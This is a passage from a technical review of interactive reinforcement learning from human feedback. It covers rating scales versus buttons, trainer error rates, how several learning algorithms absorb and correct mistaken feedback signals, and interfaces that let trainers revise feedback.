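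These inconsistencies didn't make the scale measurably less useful as a guide to the task. The researchers correlated people's feedback with the quantities that three algorithms try to learn: advantage for COACH, a scaled action value for TAMER and the ranking of actions for Policy Shaping. They found no significant difference between the formats in any of the three correlations. People took just under 30 minutes on average with the scale and a little over 29 with the buttons.

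### How STEADY sorts and weights ratings

Yu and colleagues then designed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics). It turns each rating into a positive or negative value based on how that trainer uses the scale, so an algorithm made for two buttons can learn from the ratings.

1. STEADY divides the first 20 ratings at their average, putting those above it in a "good" pile and the rest in a "bad" pile.
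2. It tries each new rating in both piles and keeps it in whichever leaves the piles further apart. It measures this with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the ratings in one pile would have to move to match the other. If the piles don't overlap, this is the difference between their averages.
3. It gives the rating a weight, which depends on where the rating falls within its pile.
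4. If the new rating lies within three standard deviations of both averages, STEADY usually moves the lowest "good" rating to the bad pile and the highest "bad" rating to the good pile. This reduces the overlap between them.

Suppose a trainer gives ratings of 6, 6, 9, 9 and 7, and we shorten the starting phase to the first four ratings. Their average is 7.5, so the 6s go in the bad pile and the 9s in the good pile. Adding the 7 to the bad pile would give averages of 6.33 and 9, which are 2.67 apart. Adding it to the good pile would give 6 and 8.33, which are 2.33 apart. STEADY therefore counts the 7 as bad, although it is well above the midpoint of the scale.

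To find the weight, let A be the share of the rating's own pile that lies between the two averages, and B the share that lies between the rating and its own pile's average. The weight is

1 + A + B, if the rating is on the side away from the other pile

1 − A + B, if it is on the side towards the other pile

If we fit a bell curve to the bad pile of 6, 6 and 7, A is about 0.5 and B about 0.4. The 7 is on the side towards the good pile, so its weight is about 0.9 and the agent receives −0.9. Another 6 would be on the other side and count as about −1.7. Subtracting the midpoint would have turned the 7 into +2 and the 6 into +1.

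For ratings on the side of their pile facing the other pile, the second formula gives more weight to those closer to the other pile. This is odd, because one would expect a borderline rating to deserve less confidence.

Yu and colleagues tested STEADY by training a separate TAMER agent on each person's recorded feedback and running it ten times on the real robot. They measured performance by environment reward, which could range from −50 to 14. The table shows how much more reward the agents earned on average with STEADY than with each alternative.

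| Alternative | STEADY's lead |
|---|---|
| Two buttons | 4.22 |
| Scale, divided into good and bad at the midpoint | 4.99 |
| Scale, with the midpoint subtracted | 5.12 |
| Scale, divided at the average of the last 20 ratings | 6.07 |

All four leads were statistically significant. They imply that two buttons did slightly better on average than any of the simpler ways of using the scale, so a designer who replaces two buttons with a scale and subtracts 5 may gain nothing. The moving average did worst, even though the researchers tried window sizes from 1 to 200 before choosing one.

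The results don't show how much of STEADY's advantage came from the extra detail in people's ratings. Different people used the two formats, and every button press carried the same weight, whereas STEADY weighted some ratings much more than others. The agents also learned from recordings, so trainers couldn't respond to the agent they were teaching. Yu and colleagues note that repeating each clip only once can't show how people's standards change over longer periods.

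### Keeping only the order

Another approach is to treat ratings as ordered categories, so that "good" is above "ok" but not by any fixed amount. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate whole clips of behaviour and trained a model to predict the reward at each step. The model adds up its predicted rewards for each clip, sorts the clips by total, and sets the category boundaries so that each category contains as many clips as the person put there. If someone calls only 10% of clips "bad", the lowest 10% of totals form that category. The method can therefore handle a trainer who never rates below 6.

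This method pulls the totals in each category towards the middle of its range, although some "good" clips may be much better than others. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, removed both the boundaries and the pull towards the middle. Their method, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), takes one clip from each category, ranks the clips by predicted total reward and compares the ranks with the person's ratings. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the average squared difference:

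loss = (1/n) × sum of (predicted rank − rating)²

Suppose a person rates three clips 0 (bad), 1 (ok) and 2 (good), and the model predicts totals of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5. The predicted ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. If the totals change to 1.0, 3.2 and 4.5, the loss falls to 0. Totals of 1.0, 1.1 and 400 would also give 0, because the loss depends only on their order. Ordinary ranks stay fixed until two clips swap places, so the training algorithm can't use them to tell which way to adjust the model. R4 therefore uses a smooth approximation to the ranks.

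Inconsistent ratings do limited damage under this loss. Kharyal and colleagues show that when ratings are noisy, the best predicted rank for a clip is its average rating. The model can therefore rank clips correctly as long as better clips get higher ratings on average, even if the person often misjudges individual clips.

R4 doesn't need a line between good and bad, but if all the clips are the same length, it leaves the same arbitrary constant in the rewards as learning from comparisons does. This did no harm in Reacher, one of the study's two tasks, in which a robot arm moves to a target and every episode lasts 50 steps. In the other task, Hopper, a one-legged robot hops forward, and an episode can end early if the robot falls. The Hopper clips varied in length, and the shorter ones often showed falls. Low ratings for these clips would probably have taught the model that staying upright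 was worth more than ending quickly.

Eight people took part, seven of them in Reacher and six in Hopper. They chose their own scales, using between 4 and 12 categories, and could add a lower value if they saw something worse than anything they had rated. They could also replay or skip a clip. Kharyal and colleagues trained agents on 100 ratings from each person, using both R4 and the earlier method of White and colleagues.

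| Task | Average final reward with R4 | With the earlier method | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.0047 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.0055 |

Participants rated their overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high), using a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. Mental demand and effort both averaged 2.29. The first three participants didn't fill in the questionnaire because the researchers added it partway through. Most of the eight worked in computing, three of them in reinforcement learning, so other users might find the task harder. The study shows that R4 makes better use of ratings than the earlier method, but it doesn't show that ratings are better than buttons, because no group used two buttons.

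Rating finished clips also differs from live training because a person who can replay a clip of up to 200 steps has more time to choose between a 7 and an 8 than someone watching Sophie reach for the spoon.

### Rating without stopping

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested a scale that people could use in real time. The trainer moved the mouse over a window, instead of clicking, to indicate how well the agent was doing, and the system read a value between −1 and 1 at every step. The system assumed that the feedback lagged behind the agent's behavior by a fixed one or two seconds, depending on the task, and added the value to the environment reward. A neural network also learned to imitate the trainer's feedback so that it could take over when the trainer left.

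The researchers recruited 50 people with no experience of the tasks or the algorithm. With ten minutes of their feedback, agents in two maze games, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, had a success rate up to 30% higher than the same algorithm with environment reward alone. That figure comes from the 15 people who scored highest on tests of skills such as reaction time and mental rotation, but the average for all 50 was also well above the result with environment reward alone. In the third game, Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well.

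GUIDE's success rate was also up to 50% higher than that of a modified Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER that learned from separate positive and negative signals. But GUIDE's agent also received environment reward and took future reward into account, and the Deep TAMER agent did neither. The advantage could have come from the scale or from either of these other differences.

GUIDE also gives human reward a fixed weight. In the two maze games, the environment reward was −1 per step and +10 for success, so a trainer who left the mouse at +1 would cancel the time penalty.

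In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the recordings from these 50 people and found that trainers often gave very different values to nearly identical behaviour at different times. The problem was clearest in the two maze games. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration early in a session and later expect the agent to go straight for the goal.

The system compares each rating only with others given at about the same time. Ten consecutive ratings cover about five seconds and provide 45 pairs. In each pair, the system treats the behaviour with the higher rating as better, but records a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the range. A trainer whose ratings drift from around 0.2 early on to around 0.7 later causes little trouble, because the system never compares the two periods directly.

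Agents trained on these comparisons did better in all three games than agents trained on the raw values when the feedback came from the 15 people who had scored highest on the tests. When it came from all 50 people, they did slightly worse in Find Treasure. The best results came from having the 50 people's reward models vote on which behaviour in each pair was better, but a product with one trainer can't do that. Both methods used the same recordings, so they differed only in how the system interpreted the ratings. The results support keeping the order of ratings within short periods and discarding their exact size, provided the trainer is reasonably reliable.

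### Saying which way to change

A trainer may know that a robot should have turned further left but not whether its turn deserved a 4 or a 6. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) collected relative cues such as "more to the left". A cue gives more information than evaluative feedback, but the trainer doesn't have to specify the exact action. A model learns to predict the cues and then adjusts the agent's proposed actions in small steps.

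The researchers compared cues with a binary label that they called scalar feedback. An action counted as good if it was within 5 degrees of the correct one in a billiards game, or within 20 degrees when guiding a four-legged robot to a goal. Cues produced the same improvement with a fifth as many labels in billiards and almost a tenth as many in robot navigation.

Geometry explains much of this. In the navigation task, only 40 of the 360 degrees count as good, so a robot that picks directions at random will get a "bad" label about 89% of the time. Each "bad" label rules out only a narrow band of directions, whereas a cue to turn clockwise or anticlockwise rules out about half the circle.

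The cues in these comparisons came from programs that already knew how to perform the task. For a test on a real robot, the researchers gave the cues themselves, choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". They gave 500 cues in less than 40 minutes, or about one every five seconds, and the robot then got through obstacle courses with few collisions. They didn't time people giving binary labels, so the study doesn't show how much human effort cues would save.

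Cues worked less well when the robot needed to change its behaviour substantially. In a new environment with doorways and narrow corridors, the original policy succeeded 68% of the time. After cues were used to adjust the policy, with no limit on how far the model could turn the robot, the success rate fell to 61% and the collision rate rose from 4% to 21%.

### Choosing a format

Simulated trainers can show how much information a feedback format could provide if people used it as the algorithm assumes. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) compared a slider with a three-way choice, both in simulation and with people. Users saw two robot movements and either set the slider to show how strongly they preferred one or chose "A", "B" or "about equal". In the driving simulation, when the system chose its questions well, the slider led to the best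 possible behaviour within 20 questions, while the three-way choice reached 97% of the available reward.

People then taught a robot to serve a drink in two studies, with 18 and 14 participants. The slider again led to better predictions of their later answers (p < 0.001), although those answers were also slider positions, which may have favoured it. But people didn't rate the robot's final behaviour significantly higher when they had taught it with the slider, and they found the three-way choice easier to use. The simulated users had also been steadier than real ones. On a slider from −1 to 1, Wilde and colleagues gave the simulated users random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, but they assumed 0.35 in the user studies, based on pilot trials with people.

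A simulated trainer can also make a format look worse than it is. White and colleagues found that using more rating categories helped a simulated two-legged walker but harmed a four-legged one. They suspected that the harm came from where they had set the boundaries between simulated ratings. If so, the result is weak evidence about how many categories a person should have. Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap between agents trained on simulated and human ratings, but their participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment reward, which a simulated trainer would rate alike. They cite a review of algorithms that learn from comparisons, published between 2012 and 2024, in which fewer than half of the algorithms had been tested on people other than the researchers themselves.

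For live training, two buttons are safer if the system cannot learn how a particular person uses a scale. A scale becomes worthwhile when the system can collect enough ratings to learn this, as STEADY does, or can compare ratings given close together. Ordered categories suit people who can review clips at their own pace, and cues suit actions such as steering, where the trainer can easily see which way the agent should have gone. A more direct test of buttons against a scale would have the same people train the same live learner with both. Yu and colleagues used recorded clips and a different group for each format, and Zhang and colleagues changed the learning algorithm along with the format.

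## What does it take to cancel one mistaken signal?

Someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can cancel it, so the cause of the mistake matters as well as its size. A trainer who presses "bad" by accident usually realizes it immediately. But someone who wrongly believes that Sophie should stir the flour before adding the eggs won't notice the mistake, and will press the wrong button every time Sophie gets the order right.

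### How trainers go wrong

| Mistake | Example | What is wrong in the record | When the trainer can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button | The trainer means "good" for the eggs but hits "bad" | One signal | At once |
| Right button, too late | The "good" for the eggs arrives after Sophie has turned to the oven | One signal, credited to the wrong action | Perhaps when Sophie starts to behave oddly |
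| Misjudged action | The trainer criticises Sophie for picking up the spoon, although she needs it next | Every signal for that action in that situation | When the result becomes clear |
| Misunderstood task | The trainer thinks the tray should go into the oven empty | Signals throughout the session | When someone explains the task |

Griffith and colleagues designed Policy Shaping for errors such as pressing the wrong button. They assumed that the trainer knows the right answer but that the agent sometimes receives the wrong label. Errors of this kind are independent of each other, so later labels outweigh them. Cederborg and colleagues, who used the same formula, point out in a footnote that a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. If a trainer wrongly labels an action "bad" four times and C is 0.8, the formula gives a probability of only 0.4% that the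 action is right. Once the trainer realises the mistake, it takes four "good" labels to get back to 50%. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz based the REPaIR learning framework on a similar observation, that the quality of feedback can depend on the situation and the action.

A trainer can also be consistent but have too narrow an idea of the task. Cederborg and colleagues included a simulated trainer that had one winning strategy for Pac-Man and criticised any departure from it, even one that would also have won. On one board, this trainer's feedback raised the agent's score only from 354 points to 372, while people's uninstructed feedback raised it to an average of 413.

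Sometimes the trainer and the agent have different information about what is happening. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe how Knox trained a wheeled robot called Nexi with a remote control that had one button for praise and one for criticism. Nexi had to choose its movements based on the position of an object that Knox could move. When the object left the range of the tracking cameras, Nexi kept using its last known position, while Knox judged the robot's movements by where the object really was. This was the most common reason for failed sessions, so the researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the system lost track of the object. Nexi also took a moment to start moving after it changed actions, so a reward could be assigned to the wrong action. The researchers therefore made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds.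 Knox had helped to invent the algorithm, so these mistakes didn't come from inexperience.

### How often trainers are wrong

To measure errors, researchers need a task with a known right answer. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) used Mountain Car, where the best action is nearly always to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. They explained this to 20 students with no experience of machine learning. Ten then used two keys to judge the car's last action, and the other ten told the car which way to accelerate next. Both groups had 500 milliseconds per step to respond.

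Advice about the next action was correct almost twice as often as judgements of the last one. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the same group reports that the judgements were about 48% accurate on average, which is no better than tossing a coin. Two-button feedback that is wrong half the time contains no information about what the trainer wants, as *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) notes. In that paper's tests with feedback at every step, the agent learned the task fully as long as the error rate stayed below one half.

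Bignold and colleagues suggest that many of the judgements arrived one step late. Late advice such as "accelerate left" is usually still good on the next step, but a late "that was wrong" may apply to a different action, because an untrained agent changes its action often. The errors in advice clustered where the best action changes, which supports this explanation.

A rough calculation suggests that lateness isn't the whole explanation. If every trainer judged perfectly but with a delay spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, half the presses would land on the next action. About 66% of the judgements in the study were positive, so if the car picked one of its three actions at random, a late press would still match the new action about 45% of the time (0.66 × 1/3 + 0.34 × 2/3). Overall accuracy would then be about 72%, well above 48%. Some people must have been slower, or have judged something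 other than the single action, such as whether the car was making progress.

The 48% figure shows how badly a press can fit the single step a system attaches it to, but trainers can still know enough to teach an agent. Knox and Stone's Mountain Car agents used an algorithm that allowed for delayed feedback, and their 19 trainers taught them to reach the top even though the car acted more than three times as fast.

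Other studies suggest lower error rates when people have more time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts compared the behaviour of simulated robots according to a stated rule. They made mistakes in 12.8% of comparisons with a standard interface that showed two robots at a time, and in 10.8% with a new interface.

The experiment in which Yu and colleagues showed people the same clips twice also gives an estimate of the error rate. People with two buttons gave the same answer 76.3% of the time. If each person had a fixed opinion of every clip and pressed the wrong button at random a fraction e of the time, the two answers would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which equals 76.3% when e is about 14%. The true rate of random errors was probably lower, because some people also changed their standards. However, the calculation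 doesn't count misjudgements that people made both times.

None of these studies counts accidental presses separately. Designers often have to assume how much feedback is correct, as Cederborg and colleagues did when they set the share to 70%. Methods that filter feedback automatically have to handle more errors, and *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports learning from feedback with up to 40% of its labels wrong.

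### One opposite press in the same situation

A trainer who notices a wrong press would naturally try to correct it by pressing the other button. We can estimate how well this should work in each learner by working through the update rules by hand, though these worked examples are not experimental results. Suppose the trainer meant to press "good", worth +1, but pressed "bad", worth −1. The agent then returns to the same situation and repeats the action, and the trainer presses "good".

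| Learner | Before | After the mistaken "bad" | After one "good" | If the trainer had pressed "good" the first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Shaping (C = 0.8, one earlier "good") | 80% | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| TAMER (step size 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Q-learning (step size 0.2, no later reward) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| COACH (step size 0.3, three equally likely actions) | 33% | 27% | 34% | 40% |

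In Policy Shaping, the two labels cancel exactly. The difference between "right" and "wrong" labels goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, and the order of the presses doesn't matter. This only removes the mistake, so the trainer has to press "good" a second time to record the praise.

COACH doesn't quite return to its starting point, because the first press changes the policy and therefore the size of the next step. The table assumes that the trace is empty before each press, but it rarely is for a robot that acts 30 times a second.

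The first press of "good" raises TAMER's estimate to 0.36, recovering only about half of what it lost. The second raises it to 0.488 and the third to 0.59, so it takes three presses to get past the original 0.5. A mistake is harder to correct when the agent has learned the action better. From an estimate of 0.9, a mistaken "bad" lowers the estimate to 0.52, and seven presses of "good" bring it back only to 0.899. From an estimate of 0, a mistaken "bad" lowers it to −0.2, and a single "good" raises it to 0.04.

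Here, the correcting press reduces the mistake's effect no more than any other later signal for the same action. If two TAMER agents receive identical feedback except that one also receives the mistaken "bad", their estimates differ by 0.3 right after the mistake. Each later signal for that action, whether praise or criticism, shrinks the difference by a fifth, so after ten signals it is about 0.03.

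All this depends on the agent repeating the action. A TAMER agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, so if the mistaken "bad" lowers the original action's estimate to 0.2 while a worse alternative stands at 0.3, the agent switches to the alternative. The trainer then has no chance to praise the original action. Criticising the alternative lowers its estimate to 0.04, and the agent goes back to the original action. Knox and Stone rely on this kind of criticism to make the agent explore. It repairs the behaviour, although both estimates end up lower than before the mistake.

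Q-learning can also spread a mistake to earlier actions before the trainer corrects it. In the earlier example, one "good" gave tipping in the eggs a value of 0.3, which later raised the value of picking them up by about 0.07. If that "good" was a mistake and the trainer presses "bad" the next time Sophie tips them in, the value of tipping falls to −0.09, but the value of picking up the eggs stays at about 0.07 until she picks them up again.

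### When the agent has moved on

A trainer who notices they have pressed the wrong button will usually press the other one within a second or so, without waiting for the situation to recur. The effect depends on how fast the agent acts.

In a slow task, a correction can cancel a mistaken signal completely. Knox and Stone's basic TAMER algorithm checks once per step for feedback given since the previous step, and makes no update if the value is 0. In Tetris, each step lasted more than a second. If the system adds up signals, a "bad" and a "good" within one step sum to 0, and the agent learns nothing from either. Sophie received only the latest signal in each cycle, so a quick "good" would replace the "bad" and count as praise without a further press.

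In a fast task, the correction may miss the original action altogether. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that a signal refers to something the agent did between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. This window is 0.4 seconds wide, so two presses more than 0.4 seconds apart refer to periods that don't overlap. The second press then removes none of the mistaken credit and instead gives credit of the opposite sign to whatever the agent did next.

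With COACH, a later −1 cancels only part of a mistaken +1. Suppose the trainer presses −1 one second, or about 30 steps, after the mistake. With a decay factor of 0.95, the actions that earned credit from the +1 then have only 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of their earlier weight, so the −1 removes about 21% of their credit and leaves 79%. It also penalises everything the robot did in between.

If an action at full weight counts as one unit, the +1 adds 20 units of credit over a long history and the −1 subtracts the same total, about 4 units from the actions that the +1 rewarded and 16 from those that followed. If the robot was standing still in front of the ball the whole time, the two presses nearly cancel, because they apply to the same behaviour. But if it was turning before the first press and driving forward after it, it ends up more likely to turn and less likely to drive forward. Even a correction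 after 0.2 seconds, about as fast as people can react, removes only 74% of the original credit.

### When praise and criticism have different values

Compensation is simple in a symmetric scheme because one opposite press is the same size as the mistake. If a mistaken press was worth +4 and criticism is worth −1, the trainer has to work out how many presses to give, which depends on the learner. Policy Shaping counts labels, so one press of criticism is enough. In a tabular TAMER agent with a step size of 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 1.2 after the +4. Two presses of −1 lower it to 0.76 and then 0.41, which is already below the original estimate, so a trainer who gives four to offset the +4 will overcorrect.

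COACH multiplies its trace by the size of the signal, so it takes four presses of −1 to match a +4. But in the robot experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, the +4 signal's trace also decayed much more slowly than the −1 signal's, with a factor of 0.9999. If the trainer could give all four presses immediately, they would cancel the credit for the most recent action, but an action 100 steps (3.3 seconds) earlier would lose only 0.02 of the 3.96 it received from the +4. Over the past minute, the four presses would remove about 1% of the total credit.

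A −4 signal with the same slow decay would work far better. If the trainer gave it one second after the mistake, it would remove 99.7% of the credit from the earlier actions, but it would also penalize each of the 30 steps in between by nearly 4. A useful corrective signal has to match the size of the mistaken one and reach as far back in time.

### When the agent takes a correction for a new judgement

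None of these four learners lets the trainer take back a signal. The agent treats a correcting press like any other, so praise meant as a correction may reward whatever the agent is doing at the time. If Sophie has already turned to the oven with the bowl still unstirred, a "good" meant for the eggs encourages that turn instead.

With TAMER, a correction can make the mistake worse even if it is applied to the right action. This is because weak praise lowers a high estimate, as it did for MacGlashan and colleagues' robot. Suppose a burst of quick presses has raised the estimate to 3 and the step size is 0.2. A mistaken −1 lowers the estimate to 2.2, and a single +1 then lowers it to 1.96. To repair the mistake, the trainer would have to repeat the original burst.

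COACH avoids this problem, and trainers may also need to do less to deliberately make up for a mistake if their feedback reflects how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose the right action is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and the agent takes the right one 90% of the time. The right action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour is 0.1, so the trainer would give it little praise. If a mistaken "bad" lowers that share to 70%, the advantage rises to 0.3 and the trainer would praise the right action more. This would help the agent recover even if the trainer didn't remember the mistake. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dogs, though, people's feedback only partly followed this pattern.

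### What exact retraction requires

To retract a signal exactly, the system needs a record of what the signal did, including which actions received credit and how much. It also needs a way to work out what the agent would have learned without it. How much work this takes depends on the learner.

In Policy Shaping, the system cancels a mistaken signal by subtracting one label from the count for that state and action. This works no matter how late the trainer notices the mistake. Cederborg and colleagues collected all their feedback before the agent started learning, so in a study like theirs the researchers could delete a bad label from the file.

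**TAMER with a table.** If the system has saved the estimate from just before the mistake, it can work out the correction directly. Removing a signal h changes the current estimate by

α (H − h) (1 − α)^m

Here H is the saved estimate, α is the step size, and m is the number of later updates to the same entry. In the earlier example, H was 0.5, h was −1 and α was 0.2, and three presses of "good" had brought the estimate back to 0.59. Adding the correction of 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.8³, or about 0.15, gives 0.74, the same value that three presses of "good" would have produced from 0.5 without the mistake. When situations share features, the mistake also affects later updates of similar situations, so it is easier to repeat the training from the saved data.

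**TAMER with stored examples.** Nexi's version kept every example and predicted the reward for an action from the most similar ones. Because it recalculated each prediction from the examples, it could have removed a mistaken signal by subtracting its share from each example that had received credit. Knox and colleagues didn't add this, but they limited the harm from mistaken feedback by averaging over more examples as training went on. The number of examples averaged was the square root of the total for that action, rounded down, so a wrong example could count for a third of a prediction after nine examples and a tenth after 100.

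In Q-learning and COACH, each update depends on the learner's state at the time, so the system must restore a copy of the learner saved before the mistake and replay everything since, except the mistaken signal. For COACH, the copy must include the trace as well as the policy. Replaying a minute of training on MacGlashan and colleagues' robot would take about 1,800 steps.

Stored feedback can keep misleading an agent if nobody corrects it. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that keep a trainer's advice and reuse it whenever the same situation comes up. Its simulated trainers never commented twice on the same case, so no later signal could correct a wrong one. An agent that keeps following wrong advice won't learn the best policy, and the paper argues that a program can't identify the bad advice without already knowing the solution. Its agents therefore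 rely less on all advice as time passes. A trainer who has just hit the wrong key knows which signal to remove without knowing the solution, but the system has to offer a way to remove it. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), for example, displays some of the user's earlier scores and lets the user revise them.

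Even a perfect replay can use only the experience the agent had. After a mistaken "bad", the agent may have avoided the right action for some time, and the trainer will have reacted to what it did instead. If a mistaken signal kept Sophie away from the bowl for a minute, deleting it restores her estimate for tipping in the eggs, but the record still contains no feedback on what she would have done there in that time.

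## Which interfaces let trainers take back or repair feedback?

Even if a system could work out what an agent would have learned without a mistaken signal, the trainer would need a way to tell it which signal was mistaken. Few interfaces for training agents offer one. Some help trainers avoid mistakes by letting them check a signal before the agent receives it or pause the agent while they think. Others have an "undo" that reverses the agent's last action but leaves the mistaken signal in the record.

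### Before the agent receives the signal

In Sophie's Kitchen, trainers could see and adjust the value on the screen while they dragged the mouse, and Sophie received it only when they let go. Trainers could therefore correct mistakes in sign and size before sending the value, but adjusting takes time. Sophie waited briefly after each action, so a short delay did little harm. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds would make about 15 more in the half second that an adjustment might take.

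Trainers can't adjust feedback after they press a button. A designer could delay each press by a second and give the trainer a key to cancel it. With TAMER, the system could pass on the original time of the press so that the right actions still got the credit. With COACH, it would have to keep a copy of the trace from that moment. The delay would make the agent react to all feedback a second later, which could frustrate trainers who want to see an immediate response.

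Working from a recording removes the time pressure. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters watched recorded episodes in which one player followed another's instructions. They scanned through each episode with the cursor and marked the moments when the player made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, picking up the duck was a positive event and wandering into a different room was a negative one. Because raters chose the moments themselves, the system didn't have to estimate their reaction times. But raters couldn't see the agent respond to their feedback as they gave it.

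An interface can also let people decline to answer. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, compares six interfaces for collecting feedback, including one from 2017 that showed people two clips of an agent and had separate keys for a tie and for "can't tell". The "can't tell" key keeps guesses out of the feedback data. A live trainer with two buttons can decline only by staying silent, and some learning algorithms treat silence as a judgement.

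None of this helps a trainer who is confident but wrong. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tried to improve people's judgement through practice. They randomly assigned 20 people to two groups of ten. Both groups used a slider to reward single movements of a small robot arm learning to reach a target. During practice, one group also saw the ideal reward on a second bar beside the slider.

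With distances in millimetres, the ideal reward was

−0.01 × (distance from the target² + length of the movement²)

An arm that is 30 mm from the target and moves 20 mm earns −0.01 × (900 + 400) = −13, whether it moves towards the target or away from it. The learner can still learn the right direction because it takes later rewards into account. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that giving the same reward in both directions is counterintuitive, and a trainer who praised every movement towards the target would be giving the wrong values. The practice sessions therefore varied the direction of the movement, its length and the distance from the target separately, before introducing random cases.

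Before and after practice, everyone rewarded eight movements in the practised task and eight in a new task, where the arm had to reach a line instead of a point. The table shows the change in the group that had seen the ideal reward.

| Measure | Practised task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the person's rewards | 83% lower (p < 0.001) | 64% lower (p < 0.001) |
| Error in the robot's movements | 89% lower (p = 0.013) | 70% lower (p = 0.27) |

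The other group didn't improve significantly on either task. The paper's abstract presents the 70% figure as an improvement, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Sun and colleagues suggest that the measure was insensitive because several policies do equally well at reaching a line.

The evidence about people's rewards is probably weaker than it looks, too. The p-values are below 0.00000001, but the Wilcoxon test used cannot produce values that small with ten people. Each person's eight rewards were probably counted as separate observations, although one person's rewards are likely to resemble each other. Even so, the error fell a lot. The method requires a practice task for which the designer already knows the ideal reward, so it is useful only if people can apply what they learn to tasks where nobody knows it.

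### While the agent is learning

The Wii controller in MacGlashan and colleagues' robot experiment could also pause training. A pause can stop the agent from moving on before the trainer has corrected a mistaken signal, though it doesn't remove the signal.

How much a pause helps depends on what happens to the eligibility trace. Suppose the system freezes COACH's trace during a pause but still accepts feedback. If the trainer pauses half a second after a mistaken +1, the actions that received credit still have 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, of their earlier weight, so pressing −1 removes that share of the credit. If the robot had kept going for a full second, pressing −1 would have removed only 21%. The trainer can also take as long as necessary to find the right button.

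If the system also restored the trace to its state at the time of the mistake, the −1 would cancel the +1 exactly, as long as the agent had received no other feedback in between. The system would need to store only one copy of the trace for each recent signal. But the robot would still have spent half a second following the altered policy and might have moved somewhere it wouldn't otherwise have gone.

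Designers can freeze a simulation at any moment, but physical robots are harder to pause. A wheeled robot on a flat floor can stop, whereas a real car halfway up a hill would roll back.

### After the signal has been sent

A useful test of revision comes from interactive machine learning, a neighbouring field in which people teach programs with examples. Users of CueFlik, a tool for searching images on the web, taught it a visual concept, such as "product photos" or "pictures with quiet scenery", by marking some images as fitting and others as not. CueFlik adjusted its measure of similarity to separate the two groups, then ranked other images by how likely they were to fit.

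In one of the CueFlik studies described in *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011), people often kept adding examples after the model had stopped improving, and their final models were worse than the best ones they had trained along the way. Several noticed the decline but had no way to return to an earlier version.

In the next study, reported by Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) in *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, users could undo and redo their actions, remove individual examples or click on an earlier model to go back to it. When these controls were available, people used them in 68% of tasks and made better models in the same amount of time. The abstract reports this improvement only for difficult concepts, so revision may matter less when a concept is easy to teach. One participant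 said that working without revision "felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".

The researchers also tested a display of the models' history, with a graph of each one's estimated reliability. CueFlik estimated this by leaving out each example in turn and checking whether it could predict that example correctly from the others. People who saw the history spent more time and took more actions, but their models were no better. Some treated the graph as a score to maximize and paid less attention to the search results. This could be a particular problem if users can delete examples, because they might raise the score by removing a correct example that didn't fit with the rest.

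Removing an example from CueFlik should retract it exactly, since the program can refit its model to the remaining examples. The collection of images also stays the same whatever the user does, whereas a mistaken signal can change what an agent experiences later. Revision could therefore help less in reinforcement learning.

*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* describes a comparable interface for agents. The user watches a recorded attempt at a task and scores it from 0 to 10. The screen also shows four earlier attempts with their scores. Two have the predicted total rewards closest to the new attempt's, and two show the robot moving similarly. The user can change any of those four scores, or skip the new attempt if it is too hard to judge.

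Changing one score can affect a lot of training data because the system learns by comparing attempts in pairs. With 300 scored attempts, one wrong score appears in up to 299 comparisons. If the user gives a failed attempt 8 instead of 2, the system treats it as better than every attempt with a score between 2 and 8. Correcting the score reverses all those comparisons.

Whenever the reward model changes, the system recalculates the rewards in the agent's stored experience. The agent then stops learning from the old values, but it doesn't start again from scratch, so further training has to gradually undo what it already learned from the mistake.

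The earlier attempts that the system shows affect which mistakes the user can notice. If the reward model has learned from the mistaken 8, it may predict a high total for the failed attempt. The system is then more likely to show that attempt when the user is scoring a good one, and the mistake should stand out. A wrong score that is close to the right one would be much harder to spot.

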